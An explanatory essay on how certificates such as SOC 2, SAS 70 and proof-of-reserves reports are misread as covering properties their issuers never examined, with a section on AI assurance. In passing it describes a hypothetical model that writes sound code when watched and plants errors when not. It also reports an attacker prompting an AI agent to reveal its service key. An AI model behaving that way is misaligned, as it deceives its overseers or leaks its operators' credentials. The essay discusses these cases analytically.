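# When organizations mistake one risk certification for coverage of another

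## What does a certificate actually attest?

*Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a certificate as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO publishes many such requirements, but other bodies do the certifying. Buyers, regulators and the public rely on certificates because they cannot inspect every supplier themselves, and they often assume a certificate covers more than its issuer examined.

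*Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011), Tommie Singleton's ISACA article for IT auditors, gives the example of a hospital that outsources its pharmacy and wants assurance that the contractor protects patients' privacy, as US health law requires. The hospital turns to a SAS 70 report, then the usual accountants' report on an outside contractor. But SAS 70 dealt with controls over financial reporting, which keep a customer's accounts correct, so an accountant could do the work faultlessly without checking who reads the prescriptions.

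The hospital makes a scope error when it treats a certificate as evidence of a property that the issuer did not examine. Readers can make the same mistake about developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. An auditor may examine how such a company guards its data, and a reader may conclude from the certificate that the company's models behave as intended.

### The parts of a certificate

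A certificate's scope consists of the thing examined, the property assessed, the criteria for judging it, and the period covered. A full description also includes the method, the intended reader, and the level of assurance. The level of assurance is how confident the examiner is in the conclusion, even if the conclusion is that a lock is mediocre. People easily confuse this confidence with how good the thing examined is.

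A SOC 2 report shows all of these parts. It is an accountant's report on a service provider's controls, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) designed it for customers who hand their data to outside companies. A recent example is the *SOC 2 Report for the Discourse Software as a Service (SaaS) System* (2026) from CDCK (Civilized Discourse Construction Kit), which develops and hosts the forum software Discourse. The audit firm Schellman examined the company and dated its opinion July 2, 2026.

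| Part | What CDCK's report contains | Where a reader finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Thing | The hosted Discourse system, without the data centers and cloud hosting that other firms provide | Auditor's opinion (Section 1), system description (Section 3) |
| Property | Design and operation of controls relevant to security | Title page, Section 1 |
| Criteria | The AICPA's security criteria, applied to CDCK's own commitments | Sections 1 and 3 |
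| Period | June 1, 2025 to May 31, 2026 | Title page, Section 1 |
| Method | Interviews, observation and inspection of records, often on samples | Section 4 |
| Level of assurance | "Reasonable, but not absolute" | Sections 1 and 4 |
| Intended reader | Customers, business partners, regulators and a few others who understand the system and the criteria | Notice inside the cover, end of Section 1 |

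CDCK, the company that makes Discourse, set the boundary of the system to be audited. According to Schellman, the auditor, CDCK was also responsible for describing the system, choosing the criteria, and identifying the risks. Schellman tested whether the description was fair and whether the controls in it worked. It did not examine the three firms that run the buildings and cloud servers Discourse depends on. In giving a favorable opinion, Schellman assumed that those firms do their part, such as keeping unauthorized people away from the machines.

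The security executive Zeltser argues in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that this arrangement gives companies an incentive to leave their weakest processes outside the boundary. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which systems the company excluded and to compare the boundary with what they rely on.

The choice of criteria matters as much. The AICPA has five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. CDCK chose only security, while Prog Leasing's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers all five. Both companies can truthfully tell customers they have a SOC 2 report, but only Prog Leasing's includes an auditor's opinion on privacy controls.

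Even a report on security may leave out much of the subject. In a SOC 3 report, a version for the general public, PwC's auditor declined to give an opinion on the firm's cybersecurity risk management program (PwC, 2023). The AICPA has a separate report for such programs, called SOC for Cybersecurity (US Department of Labor, 2022).

The criteria also refer to the company's own promises. Schellman concluded that CDCK's controls gave reasonable assurance that CDCK met its "service commitments and system requirements". Those commitments include encrypting data and taking industry-standard precautions against attack. A customer who needs more than the industry standard would need assurance from another source.

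Schellman mostly checked records. To test whether CDCK screens new employees, it inspected the completed background checks for a sample of them. CDCK also hires a specialist each year to run a penetration test, which means attacking the system to find its weaknesses. Schellman read the specialist's report and looked at what management did about the findings.

CDCK's rules require two reviews each quarter, one of who can access its systems and one of who can enter the data centers. Schellman sampled four quarters and found that CDCK had missed both reviews in two of them. Schellman's overall opinion is still favorable, because it concerns whether the controls worked "in all material respects". Someone who reads only the opinion will not learn of the missed reviews.

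Reports that share a name can cover different periods. CDCK's report is Type 2, which means the auditor tested whether controls operated over a period, in this case a year. Windsor Group AG's *SOC 2 Report* (2026) is also Type 2 but covers three months. A Type 1 report covers only the design of controls on a single date. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models for catastrophic risks, has a Type 1 report, *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025). It covers controls as of August 1, 2025, but the auditor, Insight Assurance, signed it in mid-December. By then METR had changed the main internal service it used for its evaluations, which it disclosed in the report.

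### Certification, attestation, audit and agreed-upon procedures

Standards bodies and accountants use "attestation" and "certification" differently. For standards bodies, attestation is the broader term. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the ISO definition, which is the issue of a statement that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". A company can issue such a statement about its own product. It is called certification when a third party issues it, according to the companion entry, Gaia-X's *Certification*. A note to the ISO definition adds that the statement is not in itself a legal guarantee.

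US accountants reserve "audit", strictly speaking, for financial statements. Attestation is their word for work on other subjects that are someone else's responsibility, and Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) distinguishes three kinds:

- In an examination, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give an opinion with reasonable assurance.
- In a review, the accountant gathers less evidence and reaches a conclusion with limited assurance.
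- In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out specific steps and reports the findings, with no opinion or conclusion.

A SOC 2 report is the product of an examination. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that it "is not a certification", partly because a SOC 2 examination gives the same level of assurance as a financial audit, and partly because a uniform badge would imply that every company displaying it had done the same things. In practice, the term is used more loosely, and METR (2026), in a post about two security incidents, calls its own report a "SOC 2 Type I certification". Where the difference does not matter, "certificate" can refer to all these documents, as well as to seals and marks.

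Agreed-upon procedures are especially easy to read too much into. Suppose a landlord hires an independent accountant to check a schedule of maintenance expenses and sends the resulting report to the tenants. The accountant has not told the tenants that the expenses are right. Under *AT Section 201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates US public-company audits, the intended readers agree to the steps and take responsibility for whether those steps are sufficient. The AICPA dropped that condition from its own standard in 2019. Now only the landlord has to acknowledge that the steps are appropriate, and the report can go to tenants who had no say in them, but the accountant must state plainly that they did not perform an examination or review and that the report may not suit any other purpose.

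### Certifying a management system and certifying a product

Many well-known certificates are based on management-system standards, which concern how an organization runs itself. ISO 9001 covers quality management, ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers managing AI.

*Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), states the limits of a certificate most clearly. IAF was the world association of the bodies that assess certifiers. According to ANAB's *Expected Outcomes of Accredited Certification*, the two organizations issued the statement in July 2009, and IAF merged into a successor in 2026. They wrote that ISO 9001 sets requirements for an organization's quality management system, "not for its products". A certificate does not imply that the product is superior, or that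 the product itself has been certified to any standard.

The certificate still provides some indirect evidence about products, because a company that specifies its products, monitors them and corrects its mistakes is more likely to ship good ones. In the same document, IAF and ISO tell customers to expect that a certified organization "consistently provides products" that meet customer and legal requirements, but they concede that certification does not necessarily mean that every item will conform.

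A product certificate, by contrast, covers a specified product. ERA's *Scope of certification*, a definition that the EU's railway agency takes from the ISO standard for product certifiers, requires the certifier to identify the product, the certification scheme and the standard, including its publication date. A bicycle helmet maker could hold an ISO 9001 certificate for the way it runs its factory and a product certificate for one model of helmet. Only the product certificate would give a cyclist a certifier's judgment that this model meets a helmet standard.

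### Security, safety and alignment

Information security is the protection of data, systems and model weights against theft, tampering and loss. Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that define an AI model. METR similarly describes the SOC 2 security category as saying that controls should protect information and systems against unauthorized access and keep the systems available for use.

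Alignment is whether an AI model pursues the goals and respects the limits its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Safety is broader than alignment or security. It means that a system does not cause unacceptable harm, whatever the reason, so theft and misalignment can both undermine it.

A system can be secure and still be misaligned. Suppose a company encrypts its model weights, reviews access every quarter and has never had a break-in. Its model writes sound code when it expects a person to check the work, and plants errors when it doesn't. The company's security controls could all be working, because the model has legitimate access and nobody has stolen or altered anything.

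A serious security failure can also happen without a misaligned model, and METR's post describes an incident of roughly this sort. In early 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. A flaw in the application silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server in March, prompted an agent to reveal its key to a commercial AI service, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR believes that the attacker reached no sensitive information. Nothing in METR's account suggests that a model was pursuing goals of its own, although one might fault the agent for giving a stranger the key. METR did not test whether the models were aligned, so the incident does not prove that they were.

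### Scope errors and other failures

Certificates mislead people in other ways, and these call for different remedies.

One kind of failure is a defect that the auditor misses. If a production database at Discourse had been unencrypted all year and Schellman had overlooked it, the fault would lie with Schellman, because encryption was within the scope of the examination. Better testing might have caught the problem.

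A certificate can also fail through fraud, when the examination behind it never took place. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* (2026) covers allegations of fabricated SOC 2 reports against Delve, a startup that promised to use AI to get companies through compliance in days. Discipline and licensing are the natural remedies for fraud, but they would not help the hospital in Singleton's example, whose accountant may have been honest.

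A certificate can also go out of date. Schellman warns that controls may become inadequate as conditions change, or that staff may stop following them. The AICPA allows companies to use its SOC logo for only twelve months after the report's date, according to a notice in Automation Consultants' *A Type 2 Independent Services Auditor's Report on Controls Relevant to Security* (2025). Renewal deals with this problem, but a new report with the same scope does not correct a scope error.

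These failures can overlap. Someone who took METR's SOC 2 report as assurance that no METR key would be stolen would have been relying on an examination that was seven months old by the time of the theft. They would also have misread its scope. Insight Assurance gave an opinion on the design of METR's controls and did not test whether they operated. The examination covered METR's production evaluation platform but excluded developer sandboxes and non-production accounts, and the researcher's personal server appears to have been outside its scope as well.

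## How did an accounting report come to be taken as proof of data security?

The SAS 70 report that Singleton's hospital relied on was designed to solve an accounting problem. A company's auditor has to check the figures in its accounts, including those that come from outside firms such as a payroll processor. Sending every customer's auditor to test the processor's controls was impractical. In 1992 the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70, under which one accountant would examine the outside firm and write a report that the auditors of all its customers could use. PCAOB's *AS 2601*, a current standard that descends from SAS 70, still describes these reports as "for use by another auditor".

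The payroll processor's managers decided which controls the accountant would examine, such as a rule that a second employee approves every salary change. The AICPA set no list of controls, and Singleton wrote for ISACA that the standard forbade auditors from choosing them. SAS 70 reports came in the same two types as SOC 2 reports, and only Type II required the accountant to test whether the controls worked. According to PCAOB guidance, a Type II report had to list the controls tested, their objectives, the tests and the results so that the customer's auditor could judge how useful the accountant's work was.

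### How SAS 70 became a selling point

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened financial reporting rules for US public companies. The companies now needed evidence that their suppliers' controls worked, and Zeltser writes that SAS 70 became the default way to get it. Most firms began requiring a SAS 70 audit from suppliers that affected their accounts, according to the magazine CFO.

Meanwhile, more companies were renting software and computing power over the internet. The suppliers' sales staff found that prospective customers worried most about security. A SAS 70 report could seem to address that worry because it was an independent auditor's report on a supplier's "controls". Singleton wrote that many large suppliers posted their reports online as a "seal of approval".

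Buyers encouraged the use of SAS 70, an accounting report, as proof of data security. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Security*, an August 2010 article, quotes Becky Sharpe, who ran a Nashville company that administers scholarships. Clients kept asking whether the company's data center was "SAS 70-compliant", so Sharpe looked for a hosting company that offered that. Sharpe thought the clients' IT departments were treating SAS 70 as a checklist item rather than misunderstanding it, since a yes would "check a lot of items off their list".

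Prospective customers often had little besides the supplier's word to go on. Zeltser pointed out in 2010 that AICPA guidelines allowed a supplier to share its report only with existing customers and their auditors. Some suppliers ignored this rule, but when a supplier followed it, a prospective customer could learn that the report existed and not what was in it.

According to a 2010 CFO article, NetSuite, a large supplier of online accounting software, advertised on its website until July of that year that its SAS 70 "certification" meant it had been through a rigorous audit of its control over information technology "and all related processes". The company also said that customer data was "always backed up and safely stored" and that the service was reliable "now and in the future".

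CFO showed the wording to Dan Schroeder, an accountant who specialized in SAS 70 audits and chaired the AICPA's technology committee. Schroeder answered that having a report does not mean the audit was rigorous, that no auditor uses words like "all" and "always", and that auditors expressly make no claims about the future in their SAS 70 opinions. After CFO's inquiry, NetSuite replaced these claims with a statement that it had undergone "an in-depth audit of our control environment". Schroeder thought the new version was right. It was more modest, but a buyer still could not tell from it that the audit was about financial reporting, and someone worried about stolen data could easily assume that a "control environment" includes security.

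NetSuite's marketing chief, David Downing, said the company wanted to be accurate and called on the AICPA to give suppliers guidelines for describing their audits. Sabrix, a tax-software company, said on its website that SAS 70 certification "validates" it as a "certified and trusted" provider. An executive at its parent company told CFO that this meant only that an independent auditor had examined Sabrix's controls.

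Accountants had a part in this too. Jim Reavis, who headed the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry group, told CFO that auditors were "complicit to an extent". Schroeder often received requests for SAS 70 audits of products that had no effect on customers' financial statements, such as communications software, and said that some suppliers managed to get them. As a result, some SAS 70 reports covered security controls, although the standard was not meant for that, and a buyer had to read a report to find out whether it did.

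### Gartner's criticism and the accountants' reply

In June 2010, the technology research firm Gartner published *SAS 70 Is Not Proof of Security, Continuity or Privacy Compliance*, a report by Jay Heiser and French Caldwell. Its summary, which Zeltser quotes, calls passing SAS 70 off as a security certification "a deceptive and harmful practice". In Gartner's press release the next month, reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet as *Gartner Says SAS 70 Is Not Proof of Security, Continuity or Privacy* (2010), Heiser said that suppliers who claimed to be "SAS 70 certified" showed "either ignorance or deception". In his view, a Type II report proved only that the supplier was effectively performing "those controls that they paid the auditing firm to evaluate".

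Gartner said that a Type II report gives "a very high degree of assurance" that the controls examined are effective. But the reports covered a narrow range of controls, and buyers mistook high assurance for broad coverage.

Gartner also explained why SAS 70 worked better in accounting than elsewhere. A customer's auditor could be expected to know which controls the customer needed and to notice if one was missing. Gartner did not expect the same when customers bought cloud services. It told buyers to read at least the documentation of the controls, and ideally the whole report, and to gather other evidence, such as reference checks and inspections by their own security staff. The advice was sound for existing customers, but prospective customers might not be allowed to see the report.

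Chris Schellman, who had led more than 500 SAS 70 audits and ran a firm called SAS 70 Solutions, gave the accountants' reply in Accounting Today's *Gartner Report on SAS 70 Audits Creates Confusion*. Schellman agreed that SAS 70 was not a security audit and did not lead to a certification, and said that nobody familiar with the standard would find this newsworthy. Schellman objected to the press coverage, which blamed the audits for a false sense of security, while Gartner had blamed "misuse and ignorance".

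Customers had also started asking suppliers which "controls standard" their SAS 70 audits were based on. Chris Schellman called such questions illogical because SAS 70 required no outside list of controls, and he regarded this flexibility as its strength. Peak 10, a data-center company, similarly told its customers that it reported on controls it had put in place to meet their needs, since those in a general standard might not suit its business.

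Chris Schellman was right that the standard did what it was written to do, but its flexibility also made the name uninformative. One data-center company could have a clean Type II report covering its protections against intruders, while a competitor could have one covering only billing. An auditor reading both reports would see the difference at once, but a buyer who saw "SAS 70" on the two companies' websites would not. Suppliers and buyers were responsible for misusing the standard, and its design made the misuse easy.

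### The replacement: SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3

The AICPA had begun replacing SAS 70 before Gartner complained. Its draft of a successor, *Audit Considerations Relating to an Entity Using a Service Organization*, is dated November 17, 2008. According to CFO, the AICPA mainly wanted to bring US standards closer to international ones, but it also hoped to clear up the confusion about scope.

The AICPA first divided SAS 70 in two. It kept the guidance for the customer's auditor in the auditing standards. It moved the rules for the accountant who examines the supplier to the attestation standards, which better reflected the nature of the work, as the Journal of Accountancy explained in 2010. These rules became Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements No. 16 (SSAE 16) and applied to reports from June 15, 2011. They still covered controls relevant to customers' financial reporting.

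SSAE 16 also required more of the supplier's managers. Under SAS 70 they had only picked the controls. Now they had to identify the risks to their customers' financial reporting, and then the controls that would reduce those risks. They also had to include a written statement in the report that their description was fair and the controls suitable.

Finally, the AICPA created a family of three reports under the name Service Organization Controls, or SOC.

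| Report | What it covers | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, under SSAE 16 | The supplier's management, its customers and their auditors |
| SOC 2 | Controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | Customers, regulators, business partners and others with a stake in the supplier |
| SOC 3 | The same subjects as SOC 2, without a detailed description of the system | Anyone |

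SOC 1 replaced SAS 70 for its original purpose, and SOC 2 covered what buyers had been using SAS 70 for. UWCISA's *Assurance for Cloud-based Systems* (2011), a post from a university research center, noted that SAS 70 could not be relied on to show whether a supplier could restore lost data. A customer who wanted to know this could now ask for a SOC 2 report. SOC 3 was for suppliers who wanted a report they could show the public.

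The most important change for security was SOC 2's published criteria. The supplier still designs its own controls, but the auditor judges them against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, so a reader at least knows which questions the auditor asked.

Most of this was available before 2011. Accountants had been able to issue a "Trust Services" report on the same five subjects since 2003, but Chuck Landes, an AICPA vice president, told CFO that relatively few US suppliers had used it. For years, buyers kept asking for SAS 70 even though the Trust Services report fitted their questions about security. The withdrawal of SAS 70 in 2011 probably mattered as much as the new criteria, because it forced customers to ask for something else. Lawyers also had to reconsider their contracts. SCL's *Goodbye SAS70, Hello SSAE16*, an article for technology lawyers, asked whether contracts with IT suppliers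 should now refer to SOC 2 and SOC 3.

Landes expected the new reports to "help tremendously to clear up the marketplace". Schroeder was more doubtful, and thought things would improve substantially only if businesspeople understood the new terms.

### Did the repair work?

SOC 2 largely corrected the original error of treating an accounting report as proof of data security, since a customer who asks about security now receives a report that at least covers it. Gartner forecast that by 2012 no cloud customer would accept SAS 70 alone as proof of security, but the AICPA withdrew the standard before it was clear whether buyers would have abandoned it on their own.

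Some confusion outlasted SAS 70. *CSA Drafts New SOC Position Paper* (Agcaoili and Barton, 2013) attributes part of it to buyers who did not know what each report was for. The CSA recommended a Type 2 SOC 2 report for most cloud suppliers, but with its own list of cloud controls added to the AICPA's criteria. This suggests that the CSA did not think those criteria were enough alone.

Some people began trusting a different certificate instead. Amazon announced in November 2010 that its cloud business had been certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard. According to flyingpenguin's *Amazon, ISO 27001 and Deception* (2010), a post on a security blog, a Gartner analyst who had criticized SAS 70 presented this as something altogether different. The blogger also liked the ISO standard but accused the analyst of misleading readers. ISO/IEC 27001 is about security, so it was a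 much better match than SAS 70. But it too leaves companies some choice of controls, as Zeltser warned that year, and a buyer still had to find out what Amazon's certificate covered. This is one blogger's complaint about one analyst, so it is weak evidence of a wider habit.

Zeltser's later article on SOC 2 describes how large customers began to require SOC 2 reports as the cloud market grew. Software from companies such as Vanta and Drata then made the reports affordable for startups. SOC 2 became a checkbox on supplier questionnaires, and many companies shifted their goal from demonstrating a strong security program to passing a yes-or-no check. Sharpe had described clients using SAS 70 in much the same way.

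Zeltser says suppliers have an incentive to leave weak systems outside the audit's boundary and to time the audit period to avoid months when controls are known to have failed. Both practices invite scope errors. Zeltser also criticizes some auditors for working too fast, which is a different problem that no change to the criteria will fix. The AICPA is trying to address it through peer review, in which accountants inspect each other's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says that reviewers need to look for the risks that come with high volumes of SOC 2 work. Zeltser knows of no firm that has faced discipline for a lax examination.

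When the AICPA introduced a report that addressed buyers' questions about security, it removed the worst mismatch, which was the use of an accounting report as proof of security. Readers can still misread the new report by assuming it covers systems outside its boundary or properties outside its criteria. The second mistake can arise with AI products, because their buyers have reason to care about how a model behaves as well as how the supplier guards its data.

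### Do the SOC 2 criteria cover how AI models behave?

Robertson, an accountant quoted in Lexpert's *Accountants can help allay privacy, bias, misuse issues arising from AI*, says that most organizations "already rely on SOC reports to validate their systems" and that major companies now want "the same level of assurance around AI". *AI Accuracy*, by the US accounting firm Sensiba, says that customers are asking how they can know that a company's AI can be trusted, and that SOC reports were not designed to answer this.

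Accounting firms hope to sell assurance about AI, so they have reason to emphasize the demand for it. Neither article describes a buyer who took a SOC 2 report as proof that a model behaves well, and customers who ask for separate assurance about AI may understand that SOC 2 does not provide it. The evidence that buyers of AI products often make this mistake is therefore weaker than the evidence about SAS 70, where CFO could quote the suppliers' own websites.

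The current criteria date from 2017. In 2022 the AICPA updated their "points of focus" but did not change the criteria, according to EY (2022). Points of focus are considerations listed under each criterion to help companies and auditors apply it, and a company does not have to satisfy every one.

AI can still come into a SOC 2 examination under these criteria. The accounting firm Baker Tilly advises companies to include AI risks in the existing framework. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, the outline of a webcast, treats AI as potentially relevant when it affects the system under examination or what the supplier has promised its customers. For instance, a company that promises accurate chatbot answers might have some of its accuracy controls audited if it chooses the processing integrity category. A competitor that makes no such promise could get an equally favorable report without anyone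 checking its chatbot's answers.

The AICPA has proposed to go further. In October 2026 it published a draft of new criteria, which Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, summarizes. New points of focus would cover:

- AI governance and the monitoring of models
- prompt manipulation, in which someone words an input so as to make a model misbehave
- the management of training data, and data poisoning, which means tampering with that data
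- the disclosure of AI-generated outputs, and the risks of automated decisions

The AICPA is taking comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements starting on or after December 31, 2027, but companies may adopt them earlier. In November it also proposed new criteria for how companies describe their systems in SOC 2 reports (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Both sets were still drafts in early December 2026.

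The new points of focus would bring SOC 2 closer to covering model behavior, but mainly through the company's controls. An auditor might check that a company monitors its model and that an employee reviews every alert. A favorable result would mean that the monitoring worked as the company described, but the model could still be misaligned.

The AICPA is also developing a separate product for AI with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. It is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

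AIUC-1 does test behavior. Certification involves running agents through thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents and testing them at least every quarter, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for auditors, already had a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when it earned AIUC-1 certification. The AICPA's decision to pair SOC 2 with such a standard suggests it does not consider SOC 2 sufficient for judging agents.

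Buyers could misunderstand the new product too. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the product's two sponsors call it the first comprehensive, independent review of "business risk" from AI systems and agents. A hurried buyer may overlook the word "business" and assume the review covers every kind of risk. The AICPA's Pawlicki has objected to calling a SOC 2 report a certification, but the *Journal of Accountancy* calls this product an "assurance certification".

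Sensiba offers a different way to fill the gap, an agreed-upon procedures report on a company's AI. The report contains the accountant's findings but no opinion on whether the AI can be trusted. The findings could be useful to a customer who reads them and knows which procedures matter.

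## Which certificates have been taken as proof of financial soundness?

In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX went from a valuation of $32 billion to bankruptcy, and at least $8 billion of its customers' money turned out to be missing, according to NPR (2022). Customers of other exchanges then wanted to know whether their own coins were still there. Several exchanges responded with a "proof of reserves", a report meant to show that a company has enough on hand to repay its depositors.

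### What Mazars checked at Binance

Binance, the largest exchange, hired the accounting firm Mazars, which posted its findings on December 7, 2022. This was an agreed-upon procedures report, so Mazars gave no opinion. According to Crowdfund Insider, the report was meant to offer customers "additional transparency and reassurance" about certain assets. Mazars checked whether the assets existed on the blockchain (the public record of transactions), whether Binance controlled them, and whether they were "collateralized" on the reporting date.

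Mazars compared only Binance's bitcoin holdings with its bitcoin liabilities, on a single day in November, according to PYMNTS's *Binance Auditor Pauses All Work Across Crypto Markets*, although Binance's US website said it handled more than 130 cryptocurrencies.

Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, called Mazars's report "audited proof" of reserves, according to The Block's *SEC official warns accounting firms about legal liability for crypto 'audits'*. Some journalists also described the report too broadly. Fortune's *Binance says full audit of balance sheet to be delayed* (2023) called it an "audit" and took it to mean that the value of Binance's assets "exceeded its debt", although Mazars had compared only bitcoin assets and debts. The article also mentions an accounting professor who called the report "worthless".

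On December 16 Mazars suspended this work for all its crypto clients, saying the public did not understand how limited the reports were. "They do not constitute either an assurance or an audit opinion," it told NPR. Binance asked several other firms, including the Big Four, to take over, and they refused.

It is less clear that customers believed the report. Binance said they withdrew $6 billion over three days in the week after Mazars posted it. The arrest of FTX's founder and news of government scrutiny of Binance had alarmed them, and the report evidently did not calm them. Other customers may have stayed because of it, but we cannot tell from the withdrawals how many did.

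### How an insolvent exchange can pass

Suppose an exchange owes its customers $140 million and holds coins worth $100 million. It borrows another $45 million in coins for the day of the check and returns them the next morning.

| In $ millions | Day before | Day of the check | Day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins held | 100 | 145 | 100 |
| Owed to customers | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Owed to the lender | 0 | 45 | 0 |
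| Shortfall | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An accountant who checks only the assets will find $145 million, all of it real and under the exchange's control. If the accountant also adds up the customers' balances, the exchange will appear to have reserves of 104 percent. Neither calculation counts the loan as a debt. The exchange is $40 million short throughout, and the day after the check it has about 71 cents for every dollar it owes its customers.

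Something similar happened in 2017 at Tether, which issues a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. Amid rumors that the token was in trouble, Tether and the exchange Bitfinex hired the accounting firm Friedman to verify Tether's cash as of the evening of September 15. Bitfinex had sent Tether $382 million only hours earlier, according to ACAMS's *New York Settlement Outlines Cryptocurrency's Early Banking Odyssey*.

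Tether had been counting the money as a sum Bitfinex owed it, according to the New York Attorney General's office, quoted in The Block's *Bitfinex, Tether settle with New York's Attorney General for $18.5 million*. The money was therefore not a loan, unlike in the invented example. But the office said that no reader of Tether's statements could reasonably have known the cash had arrived that same day. The companies' lawyer replied that the office had not found that Tether ever issued unbacked tokens.

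### The official warnings

In December 2022 Paul Munter, then acting chief accountant of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told investors to be "very wary" of some claims by crypto companies, as The Block's *SEC increasing scrutiny of crypto 'proof-of-reserves'* (2022) reports. The following month Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden wrote to the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, that some companies had "touted" proof-of-reserves reports as audits. According to DLA Piper's *PCAOB staff warns investors (and auditors) about proof of crypto reserve reports* (2023), they argued that the PCAOB's standards should apply to any audit by a firm registered with it, and urged it to act against such firms.

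In March 2023 the PCAOB's staff warned investors about proof-of-reserve reports, which it said were outside the PCAOB's authority. PCAOB's *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023) points out that such a report does not show whether the company borrowed the assets. The accountant has probably not examined the company's liabilities or internal controls either, and cannot know whether the company will lend the assets out the next day.

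The staff also objected to how much control the crypto companies had over the reports. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the company's management decides what the accountant will do, and can decide whether to publish the results and in how much detail. Some providers were not accountants. The staff concluded that the reports "do not provide any meaningful assurance to investors or the public".

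The SEC was more concerned with how companies described the reports. Some had presented them as equal to audited financial statements, or even as more "precise". The SEC's public bulletin *Investors in the Crypto Asset Markets Should Exercise Caution* calls this a "red flag" and gives "GAAP audit" as an example of a misleading label (GAAP is the set of accounting rules US companies follow).

In July 2023, Munter warned accountants in the SEC statement *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work* that a firm could be legally liable if a client misrepresented the firm's work. He said a firm that learns of misleading statements should consider a "noisy withdrawal", in which it publicly dissociates itself from the client. He also suggested contracts that restrict how clients may describe the work. Mazars had already withdrawn fairly openly, though it blamed the public's understanding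 rather than its clients' marketing.

The companies' language has not changed much. Bybit (2026), a large exchange, announced its "41st Proof-of-Reserves Audit" in November 2026. *Crypto.com hasn't published a proof of reserves in four years* (Wise, 2026) reports that the exchange, another former Mazars client, still cites its only proof-of-reserves report, from December 2022. Other exchanges publish theirs monthly.

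### The case for proof of reserves

The PCAOB staff's verdict is too harsh for the best of these reports. Soon after FTX collapsed, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that exchanges should not rely only on licenses and audits. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin proposed using zk-SNARKs to verify exchange reserves* explains that they could also publish mathematical proofs that customers can check themselves. An exchange would prove how much it owes its customers and that it controls at least that many coins. Buterin wrote that the two proofs together make a "proof of solvency" (The Daily Hodl, 2022).

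Proving the assets is the easier half. Each wallet has a private key, a secret code that lets whoever holds it spend the coins in the wallet. The exchange signs a message with each key, which shows that it has the key without revealing it.

To prove its liabilities, the exchange can use a structure called a Merkle tree, an approach that *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol for Bitcoin Exchanges* (2022) credits to Maxwell:

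1. The exchange turns each customer's balance into a short code, which would change if the balance changed.
2. It combines the codes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one code is left, and publishes that one.
3. It gives each customer the few codes needed to repeat the calculation from their own balance. If the customer arrives at the published code, the exchange has counted that balance.

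Newer versions use zero-knowledge proofs, which let an exchange show that its assets are at least as large as its customers' total balances without disclosing either figure.

These methods check liabilities, which an assets-only report does not, but *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) notes that a proof can be mathematically valid even though the exchange has excluded some accounts. The exchange in the example could omit customers it owes $45 million. It would then appear to owe $95 million against its own $100 million, and would not need to borrow anything.

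Only the omitted customers can discover that an exchange has left them out, and only if they check. Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026), in *LPOR*, calculated that if the exchange omits *k* customers and each has a probability *p* of checking, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If it omits 100 customers out of 10 million, the chance of discovery is just under 10 percent when one customer in a thousand checks, and over 99 percent when one in twenty does.

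Kim and colleagues assumed these rates of checking rather than measuring them, and used them to argue for a simpler design in which customers look themselves up in a public list of anonymous balances. The formula also suggests that an exchange would cheat by omitting a few large accounts whose owners rarely log in.

Borrowing is harder to rule out. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) points out that exchanges could lend each other coins for their respective checks. The Provisions protocol has an optional step that lets exchanges show they are not using the same coins, but this would not reveal a loan from a lender outside the scheme. Kim and colleagues concede that their design does not prevent short-term borrowing either.

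Buterin acknowledged the problem too, and thought exchanges should ideally update their proofs with every new block of transactions, according to CriptoNoticias. The exchange in the example would then have to keep its $45 million loan permanently, at great expense. Monthly checks also raise the cost of cheating, but by much less.

*Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* proposes combining company accounts with blockchain data. The accounts list what a company owes, including its loans, and the blockchain can confirm that the coins recorded in the accounts exist. Used this way, proof of reserves is a valuable check on one line of the balance sheet, but it is misleading when an exchange offers it in place of the rest.

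### Security certificates at crypto lenders

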